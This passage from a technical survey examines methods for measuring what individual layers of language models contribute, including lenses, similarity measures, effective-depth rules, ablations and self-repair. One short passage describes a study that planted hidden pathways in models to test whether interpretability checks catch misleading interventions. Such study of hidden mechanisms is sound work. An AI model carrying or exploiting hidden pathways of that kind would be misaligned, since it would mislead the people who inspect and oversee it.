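A translator can also perform computation that the model leaves to later layers. In the invented model, it could learn to copy the first slot into the third, so the tuned lens would predict correctly from layer 1 onward. Layer 3 would then seem to contribute nothing, even though skipping it reduces accuracy to chance. Pettyjohn and colleagues report a similar criticism from the developers of the Jacobian lens, another readout, who observe that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. The tuned lens can therefore show a prediction too early, while the logit lens can show it too late.

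Tuned-lens results for early layers also need careful interpretation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to four autoregressive models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe them as statistical guesses that the model refines as it gathers context. But a translator would favour frequent tokens even if the state contained no useful information, because its constant $b_\ell$ would then learn to reproduce the model's average output. Gupta and colleagues ran further checks on the lens and still attribute the pattern to the early layers.

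Their evidence is stronger for the middle layers, where they compared the lens with an intervention. When a model answered multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the valid options (A, B, C and D) reaching the top ranks around these layers. The researchers then copied a state from a sentiment question into the run for a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they copied the state at an early layer, but it answered *positive* or *negative* if they did so after the transition. On average, the change came at about the layer the lens had indicated.

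### How close is a readout to the final prediction?

Once each layer has a decoded distribution, researchers usually plot its KL divergence from the final one. They may also plot the *top-k overlap*, which is the share of the $k$ most likely final tokens that are also among the layer's $k$ most likely:

$$O_k(\ell) = \frac{|T_k(p_\ell) \cap T_k(p_L)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(p)$ is the set of the $k$ most likely tokens under $p$. The two curves can disagree. Suppose the final distribution after *The ferry to Dover* is 90% *leaves*, 5% *departs* and 5% *sails*, while an earlier layer gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The top tokens match, but the divergence is 0.79 bits. Now suppose the final distribution is 51% *leaves* and 49% *departs*, while the earlier layer gives 49% and 51%. The divergence is only about 0.001 bits, even though the top tokens differ.

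$k$ should suit the vocabulary. Siji and colleagues used $k = 1$ for protein models, whose vocabularies consist mainly of about 20 amino acids. With $k = 5$, two random sets would overlap by 25% on average. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces, chance overlap is practically zero.

An average curve can also hide changes that offset each other. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* therefore counts how many predictions each layer of LLaDA corrects and how many it turns from right to wrong. If a layer corrects 10% of predictions and spoils 9%, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, even though 19% of predictions switched between right and wrong.

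Neither curve captures everything a layer contributes. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats both lenses as measures of how accessible a prediction is, not of which layers compute it.

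### Reading a prediction at a blank

In an autoregressive model, researchers can use a readout from every position, because every position has to predict the next token. In a masked or diffusion model, a readout at a visible word mostly measures how well the hidden state still preserves that word.

Siji and colleagues handled this by masking 15% of the amino acids in each protein. For the masked and diffusion models, they trained the tuned lens and computed both curves only at masked positions. The study of LLaDA removes the mask token from the candidates before choosing the top one, presumably because an early state at a masked position may still resemble the mask token more than any word.

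A diffusion model also has two possible targets. Researchers can compare a layer with the final layer of the same pass, as Siji and colleagues did, or with the finished text after the last denoising step. Zhou and colleagues used the finished text when they applied the logit lens to the same four diffusion models they had probed. At masked positions in MDLM, the last layer's top token matched the finished text only 3.6% of the time at the first step and 53.1% at the last step. If the target were the final layer of the same pass, the last layer would score 100% at every step by definition.

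The denoising step also changes the shape of the profile. The table shows the percentage of positions, masked and visible combined, where MDLM's readout matched the finished text.

| Layer | Step 0 | Step 64 | Step 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 11.3 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 37.9 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 60.1 | 86.9 |

At step 0, the readout doesn't improve after layer 5, but at step 127 it improves through the last layer. Part of the difference comes from the growing share of visible tokens, since readouts at visible positions matched more than 80% of the time from layer 5 on.

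These figures come from a lens that includes MDLM's full output step. The MDLM implementation that Zhou and colleagues tested adjusts its final normalisation to the noise level. When they multiplied the states by $W_U$ without this adjustment, agreement never exceeded about 8%. For SEDD, agreement was 72% without the adjustment and 86% with it. They interpret the gap as evidence that MDLM's states are unreadable without the noise level, but the simpler lens also omits part of the model's own output computation. A lens can be checked by applying it after the last layer and confirming that it reproduces the model's output, as the study of depth growth and looping did.

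For Dream and LLaDA, Zhou and colleagues used only the logit lens. Agreement rose sharply at layer 22 in Dream and layer 26 in LLaDA, and they list only those layers and later ones as contributing to the prediction. The logit lens can't support that conclusion, because it may miss information that earlier layers store in other directions. In LLaDA, their sentiment probe had already made most of its gain by layer 14.

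### How much does each layer change the stream?

The simplest measure of change compares the length of a layer's update with the length of the stream it enters. This is the *relative update norm*:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\|u_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|}, \qquad u_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

The ratio $r_\ell$ of update length to stream length ignores the update's direction and whether later layers use it. It also tends to fall with depth because the stream grows. Suppose the initial vector and every update have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. Then $r_\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, which is 1 at layer 0 and 0.2 at layer 24. Csordás and colleagues note that a pre-norm transformer starts training in roughly this condition. Larger updates in later layers could offset the decline, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages them. The decline still matters because later layers read a normalised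 stream, in which an update of the same length has less influence when the stream is longer.

To include direction, researchers compute the cosine between the update and the stream:

$$c_\ell = \frac{u_\ell \cdot h_\ell}{\|u_\ell\|\,\|h_\ell\|}$$

Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive cosine as the layer strengthening features already in the stream, a negative cosine as erasing them, and a cosine near zero as writing something new. They acknowledge that this interpretation assumes different features occupy perpendicular directions, which is probably not true of real models. They also acknowledge that if a layer both erases and writes, the cosine doesn't register the new feature.

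Opposite changes can also cancel in the cosine. If the stream is $(5, 5)$ and the update is $(-2, 2)$, the layer weakens one feature and strengthens another. The cosine is zero, which would suggest that the layer wrote a new feature, although it only changed existing ones.

A third measure is the cosine between the states before and after a layer. It follows from the other two:

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{1 + r_\ell c_\ell}{\sqrt{1 + 2 r_\ell c_\ell + r_\ell^2}}$$

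Cosine similarity between neighbouring layers ignores length, so a layer that doubles the residual stream scores 1. It is also not very sensitive to perpendicular updates. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a mean cosine of 0.930 between neighbouring layers in LLaDA, measured over 64 denoising steps on ten maths problems. A perpendicular update 40% as long as the stream would produce that value. A cosine of 0.93 is an angle of about 22 degrees, so four or five such turns in the same plane would leave the state perpendicular to where it started. The paper notes that high similarity does not mean the layers have little effect.

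The same study uses the cosine between $u_\ell$ and $h_L - h_\ell$ to measure whether each update points toward the final state, and treats positive values as evidence of refinement. But $h_L - h_\ell$ is the sum of all the remaining updates, including $u_\ell$. If the updates were mutually perpendicular and equally long, the cosine would be $1/\sqrt{L-\ell}$. In a 32-layer model, it would rise from 0.18 at the first layer to 1 at the last, so the cosine can be positive and increase with depth without any refinement.

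### One large channel can hide everything else

Cosines become especially misleading when a single channel has a very large value. Suppose two states share a channel with the value 50, and their remaining parts are perpendicular and each have length 10. Their dot product is $50^2 = 2{,}500$, because the remaining parts contribute nothing. Each state has a squared length of $50^2 + 10^2 = 2{,}600$. The cosine is therefore

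$$\frac{2{,}500}{2{,}600} \approx 0.96,$$

although the states have nothing in common outside that one channel. Without the channel, the cosine would be 0.

The table applies all three measures to an invented stream, $(50, 10, 0)$, and four possible updates.

| What the layer does | New state | Relative update norm | Cosine of update and stream | Cosine of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
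| Replaces everything outside the large channel | (50, 0, 10) | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.96 |
| Adds a new feature and keeps the rest | (50, 10, 10) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Deletes the large channel | (0, 10, 0) | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.20 |
| Doubles the whole stream | (100, 20, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When one channel is much larger than the rest, the cosine between neighbouring states is almost the same whether a layer replaces all the other content or keeps it and adds to it. Deleting the large channel makes the cosine drop sharply, even if that channel held the same value for every token and carried no information for later layers.

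Cosine similarity may misrepresent how similar two residual-stream states are as inputs to later layers. Normalisation multiplies each channel by a learned scale, and if that scale is small for the large channel, the other channels would dominate the layer's input. Two states with a cosine of 0.96 could then give the next layer almost unrelated inputs. The two high-variance channels in Pythia 12B suggest that this is a practical problem. LLaDA also has a dominant channel, which makes it harder to interpret the high similarity between neighbouring tokens that *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* found in its early layers. Researchers can check for this effect by removing the largest channels and recomputing the cosine.

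### Comparing two layers with CKA

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how tokens relate to one another at two layers. A researcher puts the states of $n$ tokens at one layer into the rows of a matrix $X$, does the same for the other layer with $Y$, and subtracts the mean from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities at both layers.

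Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the states at a layer leaves CKA unchanged. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 1 while storing the same information in different directions, so the logit lens might work at only one of them. CKA also doesn't measure whether later layers use what the states contain.

Subtracting the mean removes a large channel only if the channel has the same value for every token. Suppose instead that the channel varies between tokens, in the same way at both layers, and has 25 times the variance of everything else combined. Suppose also that the rest of each layer varies along one direction, in a pattern unrelated to the other layer's. CKA is then $2{,}500^2/(2{,}500^2 + 100^2) \approx 0.998$, so the large channel dominates even more than it did in the cosine.

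CKA also depends on the number of tokens. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites earlier work in which some ratios of samples to channels pushed CKA close to its maximum. When there are far more channels than tokens, all the tokens can be almost equally unlike one another at both layers, which makes the two patterns match. The paper also compares different language models with each other, and reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained models with random weights and 0.612 for trained models. These figures describe pairs of models, not layers within one model, but they show that a high CKA need not come from anything the models learned.

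### The threshold decides the effective depth

Researchers often reduce a depth profile to a single number, the effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried three rules on the Qwen2.5 family of autoregressive models. Each rule is supposed to find the layer where the model stops building new features and begins to refine its prediction:

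- The cosine rule picks the layer where the average cosine between updates and the stream changes from negative to positive.
- The KL rule picks the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its highest value.
- The overlap rule picks the layer where the top-5 overlap with the final prediction first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each cell lists results for the base model, the version tuned to follow instructions, and a version that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The 1.5B and 7B base models are variants specialised in mathematics. Layers are numbered from 0.

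| Parameters | Layers | Cosine rule | KL rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 / 20 / 16 | 22 / 22 / 1 | 23 / 23 / 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 11 / 20 / 16 | 23 / 25 / 24 | 24 / 26 / 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 30 / 32 / 30 | 40 / 41 / 39 | 45 / 45 / 44 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 / 46 / 42 | 57 / 58 / 55 | 59 / 60 / 58 |

For the 7B instruction-tuned model, the effective depth is layer 20 by the cosine rule, 25 by the KL rule and 26 by the overlap rule. The cosine rule leaves seven of the 28 layers for refinement, while the overlap rule leaves one. Hu and colleagues conclude that current language models underuse their depth, but the overlap rule gives little support for that in this model. The KL and overlap rules may place the transition too late because they depend on the logit lens. A tuned lens would probably place it earlier.

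Different thresholds would also change the results. The overlap threshold of 0.3, an average of 1.5 matches among the top five tokens, is arbitrary. The KL rule is especially sensitive to the highest point on the curve. For the 1.5B reasoning model, it gives layer 1 on GSM8K, but layer 20 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, and layer 24 on AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition. A single very high value at layer 0 could explain the GSM8K result. If the divergence started at 20 bits, fell to 9 at layer 1 and stayed there until layer 22, the rule would still choose layer 1. Hu and colleagues concede that their measures are simple and show "some instability", particularly the two based on the logit lens.

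The first of Hu and colleagues' three conclusions about what affects effective depth is that it stays at a roughly constant share of the stack as models grow. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, the cosine rule gives 75%, 75%, 69% and 73% from smallest to largest. The shares under the KL rule are less regular (82%, 93%, 88% and 92%), and Hu and colleagues note a mild upward trend in the logit-lens results. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers, so the comparison covers only three depths. Csordás and colleagues, whose methods Hu and colleagues extended, had found the change of sign near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

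Long chain-of-thought training did not consistently increase effective depth either. By the cosine rule on GSM8K, effective depth is five layers greater in the 7B reasoning model than in its base model, four layers smaller at 32B, and unchanged at the other two sizes. Hu and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better results to longer outputs rather than deeper computation per token. The data are consistent with this explanation, but these rules could miss a change in what the layers compute if the transition stayed at the same layer.

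The models did not reliably use more layers on harder tasks. By the cosine rule, the 7B instruction-tuned model's effective depth was 17 on HellaSwag, 20 on GSM8K and 18 on AIME, while the other two rules each gave the same depth on all three tasks. By the KL rule, effective depth rose slightly from HellaSwag to AIME for the 14B version (40, 41 and 42) and fell slightly for the 32B version (60, 58 and 58).

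Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found that difficulty matters for individual tokens. They recorded the earliest layer at which the model's eventual prediction reached a given rank under the tuned lens. Punctuation and words such as *the* and *to* reached that rank at earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In answers of several tokens, such as *New York City*, the first token reached it at a much later layer than the others. The two findings may be compatible, because an average over a benchmark can hide differences between tokens, and even a hard competition problem contains many words that are easy to predict.

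## What does skipping a layer measure?

Skipping a layer measures how much later computation, or the model's output, changes when that layer's update is missing. Unlike a probe or a readout, it can show what later layers depend on. But the measured change combines two effects, because the model loses whatever information the layer would have added and later layers run on a state that may never have occurred in training.

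### Two runs and a comparison

Csordás and colleagues first run a prompt through the model and save the residual stream $h_\ell$ that enters each layer. They then run the same prompt without layer $s$'s update, by setting $\bar h_{s+1} = \bar h_s$, and save the altered stream $\bar h_\ell$. All other layers run as usual on whatever reaches them. For each later layer $\ell$, the propagated effect is

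$$E(s,\ell) = \frac{\|(h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell) - (\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\|}{\|h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\|}.$$

The numerator is the length of the change in layer $\ell$'s update, and the denominator is the length of its normal update. Suppose layer 20 normally adds $(3, 4)$ to the stream, but adds $(3, 1)$ when the researcher skips layer 5. The two updates differ by $(0, 3)$, which has length 3, and the normal update has length 5, so the effect of layer 5 on layer 20 is $3/5 = 0.6$. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and one extra run per skipped layer is enough to measure them all.

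The formula compares the later layers' updates because their states would always differ. Skipping layer 5 removes its update from the residual stream at every later layer, even if no later layer uses it. The later layers' updates change only if those layers respond to the missing update.

The ratio can exceed 1. If layer 20's update flipped from $(3, 4)$ to $(-3, -4)$, the ratio would be 2. The ratio can also be large just because the normal update is small. A change of length 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.06 if the normal update has length 5, but a ratio of 3 if it has length 0.1. Csordás and colleagues cap their heatmaps at 1, so all values above 1 look the same.

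The value can be high even if layer 20 doesn't use layer 5's output directly. Layer 12 may use that output to compute its own update, which layer 20 then uses. To find direct dependence, Csordás and colleagues also measure a local effect by subtracting layer $s$'s update from the input of one later layer and recording how that layer's update changes, without passing the change on. If layer 20 depends on layer 5 only through layer 12, the propagated effect is high and the local effect is close to zero.

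### Restricting the measurement to later tokens

Some layers may help only with the prediction at their own position, while others compute something that later positions use. To isolate the second effect, Csordás and colleagues skip the layer only before a random split in the prompt and measure changes only after it. In *The ferry to Dover leaves at noon*, with a split after *Dover*, they would skip the layer at the first four words and measure at the last three. The layer still runs at those last three words, so any change there must have come from the earlier words through attention.

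The architecture determines part of the resulting profile. When a researcher skips layer $s$ at the earlier words, the change can first reach later words through the attention step of layer $s+1$. No attention step follows the last layer, so skipping that layer at the earlier words has no effect on later predictions, whatever the model has learned. In Llama 3.1 70B, the effect is small from about the middle of the stack onward, much earlier than the architecture requires.

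Models with two-way attention have no "later" tokens in this sense, so Siji and colleagues use a random set of positions instead. They mask 15% of a protein's amino acids, then randomly choose between 20% and 80% of the masked positions and between 20% and 80% of the visible ones. They skip the layer at the chosen positions and measure the effect at the remaining masked positions. They repeat the draw four times per protein and report the maximum effect. For example, a protein of 200 amino acids would have 30 masked positions. One draw might skip the layer at 12 of those and at 100 visible positions, and measure the effect at the other 18 masked positions. For their autoregressive models, they keep the original split.

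Both versions measure how much the computation at one position depends on a layer running at other positions. In the causal version, every position to the left of the first word after the split is altered. In the two-way version, however, at least a fifth of the visible positions keep the layer, and attention may find similar information there. A two-way model could therefore show a smaller effect even if it depended on the layer just as much.

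Other differences could increase the effect. In a two-way model, a change can spread from altered positions to untouched ones and back over several layers, while in a causal model it can only move to later positions. Siji and colleagues also measure at blanks, where the model has no word to read and must rely entirely on context. They chose blanks because predictions there are the most sensitive to disturbance, though they saw similar trends across all untouched positions.

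These differences make it safer to compare the shapes of the two kinds of profile than their heights. A closer comparison would use random positions for the autoregressive models too, which causal attention allows.

The two versions also relate differently to generation. An autoregressive model can reuse the states of earlier tokens when it adds a new one, because causal attention keeps those states fixed. The effect of skipping a layer on later tokens therefore measures how much that layer contributes to states the model will reuse. A diffusion model recomputes every state at each denoising step. The adapted measure describes a single pass with 15% of tokens masked, which is only one of the masking rates used in a diffusion model's training and generation.

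### Residual erasure and the depth score

Csordás and colleagues also use *residual erasure*, which targets a token instead of a layer. They replace the whole state of one token after one layer with an average state, computed over many positions in maths problems, and leave all other tokens unchanged. They record the largest change in the predicted probabilities among the answer tokens. Repeating this at every layer shows up to which layer the answer depends on the state at that position.

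Suppose that erasing the state at *ferry* after layer 10 changes the predicted verb, but erasing it after layer 20 does not. The model may still be using the subject's number after layer 20, because attention could have copied it to *Dover* by then, making the original unnecessary. Residual erasure therefore finds when the prediction stops depending on a particular position, which can be before the model stops using the information from that position.

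To compare prompts, Csordás and colleagues reduce a profile to a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e_\ell}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$, which Csordás and colleagues average over all later layers at future tokens. If four layers have effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1, the score is $0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0$. The score rises when later layers account for more of the total effect. They computed it on 20 questions at each level of difficulty to test whether later layers matter more for harder questions.

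Very different profiles can have the same depth score. The score would still be 2.0 if every effect were a tenth as large, or if only layer 2 had any effect. It would also be 2.0 if layer 1 had an effect of 0.2, layer 4 had an effect of 0.1 and the middle layers had none. Getting the same score on two sets of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model processes them in the same way.

### What takes the place of the missing update?

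Skipping a layer replaces its update with zeros, an intervention called *zero ablation*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. Suppose a layer adds 50 to one channel for every token, and adds +1 or −1 to another channel depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Skipping the layer removes both the singular/plural signal and the constant 50. The constant carries no information about the text, but removing it changes every later normalisation.

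*Mean ablation* replaces the update with its average over many inputs. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, this keeps the 50 in this example and removes only the subject's grammatical number. *Resample ablation* inserts the update from another input chosen at random, and *counterfactual ablation* inserts the update from a matched input that differs in the relevant respect.

The invented four-layer model from earlier shows how the choice affects the result. Layer 1 writes +1 for a singular subject or −1 for a plural one, and layer 2 adds ten times that value to another slot. The table gives the effect of replacing layer 1's update for the prompt *The ferry to Dover*.

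| Replacement for layer 1's update | Layer 2's update (normally 10) | Effect on layer 2 | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (skipping) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Mean over singular and plural subjects | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Update from a random sentence | 10 or −10 | 0 or 2 | 50% |
| Update from *The ferries to Dover* | −10 | 2 | 0% |

The layer does the same job in every row, yet the effect on layer 2 ranges from 0 to 2. Counterfactual ablation is the only method that reduces accuracy below chance, because it gives the model wrong information instead of none.

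Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes the model treat the input as a different one, or conflicts with the rest of the state so badly that later computation becomes incoherent. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage on the task, a method they call *optimal ablation*. A constant contains no information about the input, so any damage that zeros, the mean or a resampled value cause beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing.

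They tested the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. By their definition, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and feed-forward steps, so the share for whole layers may differ.

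The choice of ablation method also changed which components seemed important. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods when suitable input pairs exist. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that maintaining performance required keeping more of the model with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

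A researcher can also replace a layer with a linear approximation. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, fit the best linear map from each layer's input to its output, substitute it for the layer, and count the layer as useful if the loss rises by more than 10%. Just over half of the layers in their 32-layer model were useful by this test. A layer can fail the test and still be essential if a linear map can do the same computation. Layer 3 of the invented model is an example, because it only copies a number from one slot to another.

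### Which change should the researcher record?

Csordás and colleagues take the maximum effect over all tokens and prompts because some later layers may matter only rarely. Suppose skipping a layer has an effect of 0.1 at 99 tokens and 2 at one token. The maximum is 2 and the average is about 0.12. A high maximum could mean that the layer matters for one difficult step in a calculation, but it could also mean that the normal update happened to be tiny at a single token. Adding more tokens or prompts can raise the maximum but never lower it. Csordás and colleagues used ten maths prompts for most of their measurements and Siji and colleagues used 40 proteins, so their maxima aren't directly comparable.

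Muhtar and colleagues average the same formula over all pairs of layers, then divide by the square root of the number of layers, which lowers the scores of deeper models. If every pair had an effect of 0.5, a 32-layer model would score more than a third lower than a 12-layer model. Part of the decline they report with depth would therefore appear even if skipping had the same average effect in every model.

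Researchers can also measure how much skipping a layer changes the model's output. Csordás and colleagues compute the length of the difference between the two probability vectors, $\|y - \bar y\|$, because it gives clearer plots than KL divergence. This distance can't exceed about 1.41 and barely reflects changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If the probability of *sinks* falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the distance may change by only about 0.001, but the model's loss rises by 6.9 where *sinks* is the next token in the text.

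Task accuracy does not capture changes that leave the top answer the same, and the measured effect of skipping a layer also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a larger effect on maths.

### Skipping a layer during denoising

In a diffusion model, a researcher can skip a layer at one denoising step or at all of them. With 32 layers and four steps, there are 128 ways to skip one layer at one step and 32 ways to skip one layer at all four steps.

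Skipping a layer at a single step can show when the layer matters, but the timing also affects how far an error spreads. Suppose the model writes the ferry sentence from seven blanks, and skipping a layer at the first step makes it keep *from* instead of *to*. If it never masks that word again, *from* remains part of the context at every later step, even though all the layers run in those steps. An error at the last step has no later steps to affect. Skipping at the first step may therefore do more damage to the finished text even if the layer contributes equally at both steps. Skipping the layer at every step combines the errors from all of them.

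Once the normal and altered runs contain different words, comparisons of their internal states are harder to interpret, because their updates differ partly due to the text. The same problem arises in autoregressive generation after the first token that differs. For a diffusion model, one solution is to give both runs the same partly filled sequence from the normal run and measure the effect at each step. Another test is to let the altered model generate freely and score the finished text. Studies of layer skipping in LLaDA have to choose between these settings, and their results describe only the setting they used.

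### States the model never met in training

Layer $s+1$ normally receives a state that layer $s$ has updated. If layer $s$ is skipped, layer $s+1$ receives the state from before that update. When the update is small, the two states may be almost the same. Early layers often make large updates relative to the residual stream, so skipping them moves the state further from what the next layer normally receives. Some of the large effects of skipping early layers may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from lost information.

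Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an intervention can easily create an unnatural state. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of one natural state, $(1, 0)$, with the second coordinate of another, $(0, 1)$, gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods moved real models' states away from their natural distribution.

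This can be harmless if the change lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it is a problem if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on normal inputs. Measuring the distance between altered and natural states may not identify the harmful cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of the planted pathways.

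They scored each check by how often it ranked a misleading intervention above a genuine success, with 0.5 as chance. When the task was to choose between *he* and *she*, two measures of distance from natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading interventions tended to leave the state closer to natural states than the genuine interventions did.

A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within the range it had in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, no version of the check was reliable, and the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

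Liu and Chen tested inserted states, but a similar check could work for skipped layers. If performance recovers when a researcher keeps later neurons within their normal ranges, abnormal activity probably caused part of the damage. *Hopscotch* (2025) suggests another check. After skipping an attention step, it trains four numbers per layer to rescale the attention and feed-forward outputs and the streams they are added to. The 128 numbers this adds to a 32-layer model can't do much to replace a lost computation, so a large recovery would suggest that much of the damage came from badly scaled inputs.

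### Later layers can make up for the loss

Skipping a layer may also do less damage than expected because later layers compensate, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 32-layer autoregressive model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured the contribution of each attention and feed-forward step in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much a step's output adds to the score of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the step's output with one from another prompt and recompute all later layers.

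In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a step could also disrupt the steps that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of the attention step in layer 18 for one prompt, the attention step in layer 20 contributed more than before. Some feed-forward steps that normally lowered the score of the top answer also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

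Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes removing a head raised the correct token's score.

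Self-repair can happen without any change in later layers. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score was 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling factor is 1.02. The new score is $(15 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 14.79$, a drop of only 0.21, so rescaling alone could explain nearly all the self-repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. Researchers can test for rescaling by fixing the normalisation factor at its value from the normal run.

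Self-repair can make a layer that the model normally relies on look redundant when judged by task accuracy. The layer's propagated effect may still be high, because later layers change their updates to compensate. A large propagated effect with little loss in performance may therefore indicate self-repair. To confirm it, researchers can compare the direct effect of each later layer before and after the skip, as McGrath and colleagues did.

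Skipping a layer can also change the next layer's update a lot because the next layer no longer has the skipped layer's update to remove. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's updates in five of seven autoregressive model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. Without any intervention, the cosine between neighbouring updates averaged about −0.2.

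Suppose one layer adds $(4, 0)$ and the next adds $(-4, 3)$, which cancels the 4. If the researcher skips the first layer, the second might add only $(0, 3)$. The second layer's update has changed by 4, relative to an original length of 5, so the measured effect is 0.8. But the stream after both layers is $(0, 3)$ either way, so comparing the states after the second layer would show no effect.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled a layer's update up and down before the next layer received it, and the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the update completely, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing update instead, especially in early layers. They caution that complete removal produces states that never occur in normal use, and that this response may be a separate kind of self-repair. Gradual scaling is therefore a useful check on layer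 skipping. If removing a tenth of an update has about a tenth of the effect of removing all of it, the full skip is less likely to have caused abnormal behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda, and Patrawala and colleagues all studied autoregressive models. If masked or diffusion models compensate for a skipped layer to a different degree than autoregressive models do, equal losses in accuracy would not mean that the models normally use the layer equally.

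### Layers that matter only together

Single-layer tests also miss layers that can stand in for each other. Suppose layers 5 and 9 both write the subject's number, and the output needs only one copy. Skipping either layer leaves accuracy at 100%, but skipping both reduces it to 50%. To detect this, a researcher can subtract the two separate losses from the joint loss:

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

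$D$ is the loss in accuracy, in percentage points. Here the interaction is $50 - 0 - 0 = 50$ points. It can also be negative. If layer $A$ writes something misleading that layer $B$ removes, skipping $B$ alone might lower accuracy by 30 points, while skipping $A$ alone or both layers doesn't lower it at all. The interaction is then −30 points, and $B$ would look essential in a single-layer test even though the model does just as well without both layers.

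Testing all 496 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model is feasible, but testing all of the more than four billion possible sets is not. Muhtar and colleagues use pairs differently. They swap two layers and measure how much the loss changes. If it hardly changes, the order of those two layers matters little. But both layers still run, so swapping doesn't test whether one could replace the other.

Interactions also make it risky to remove several layers based on one profile. In the example, layers 5 and 9 both have an effect of zero, so a researcher who removes the layers with the smallest effects would remove both. Remeasuring every remaining layer after each removal would prevent this, because layer 9 becomes essential once layer 5 is gone.

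## Where do autoregressive and masked text models do their work?

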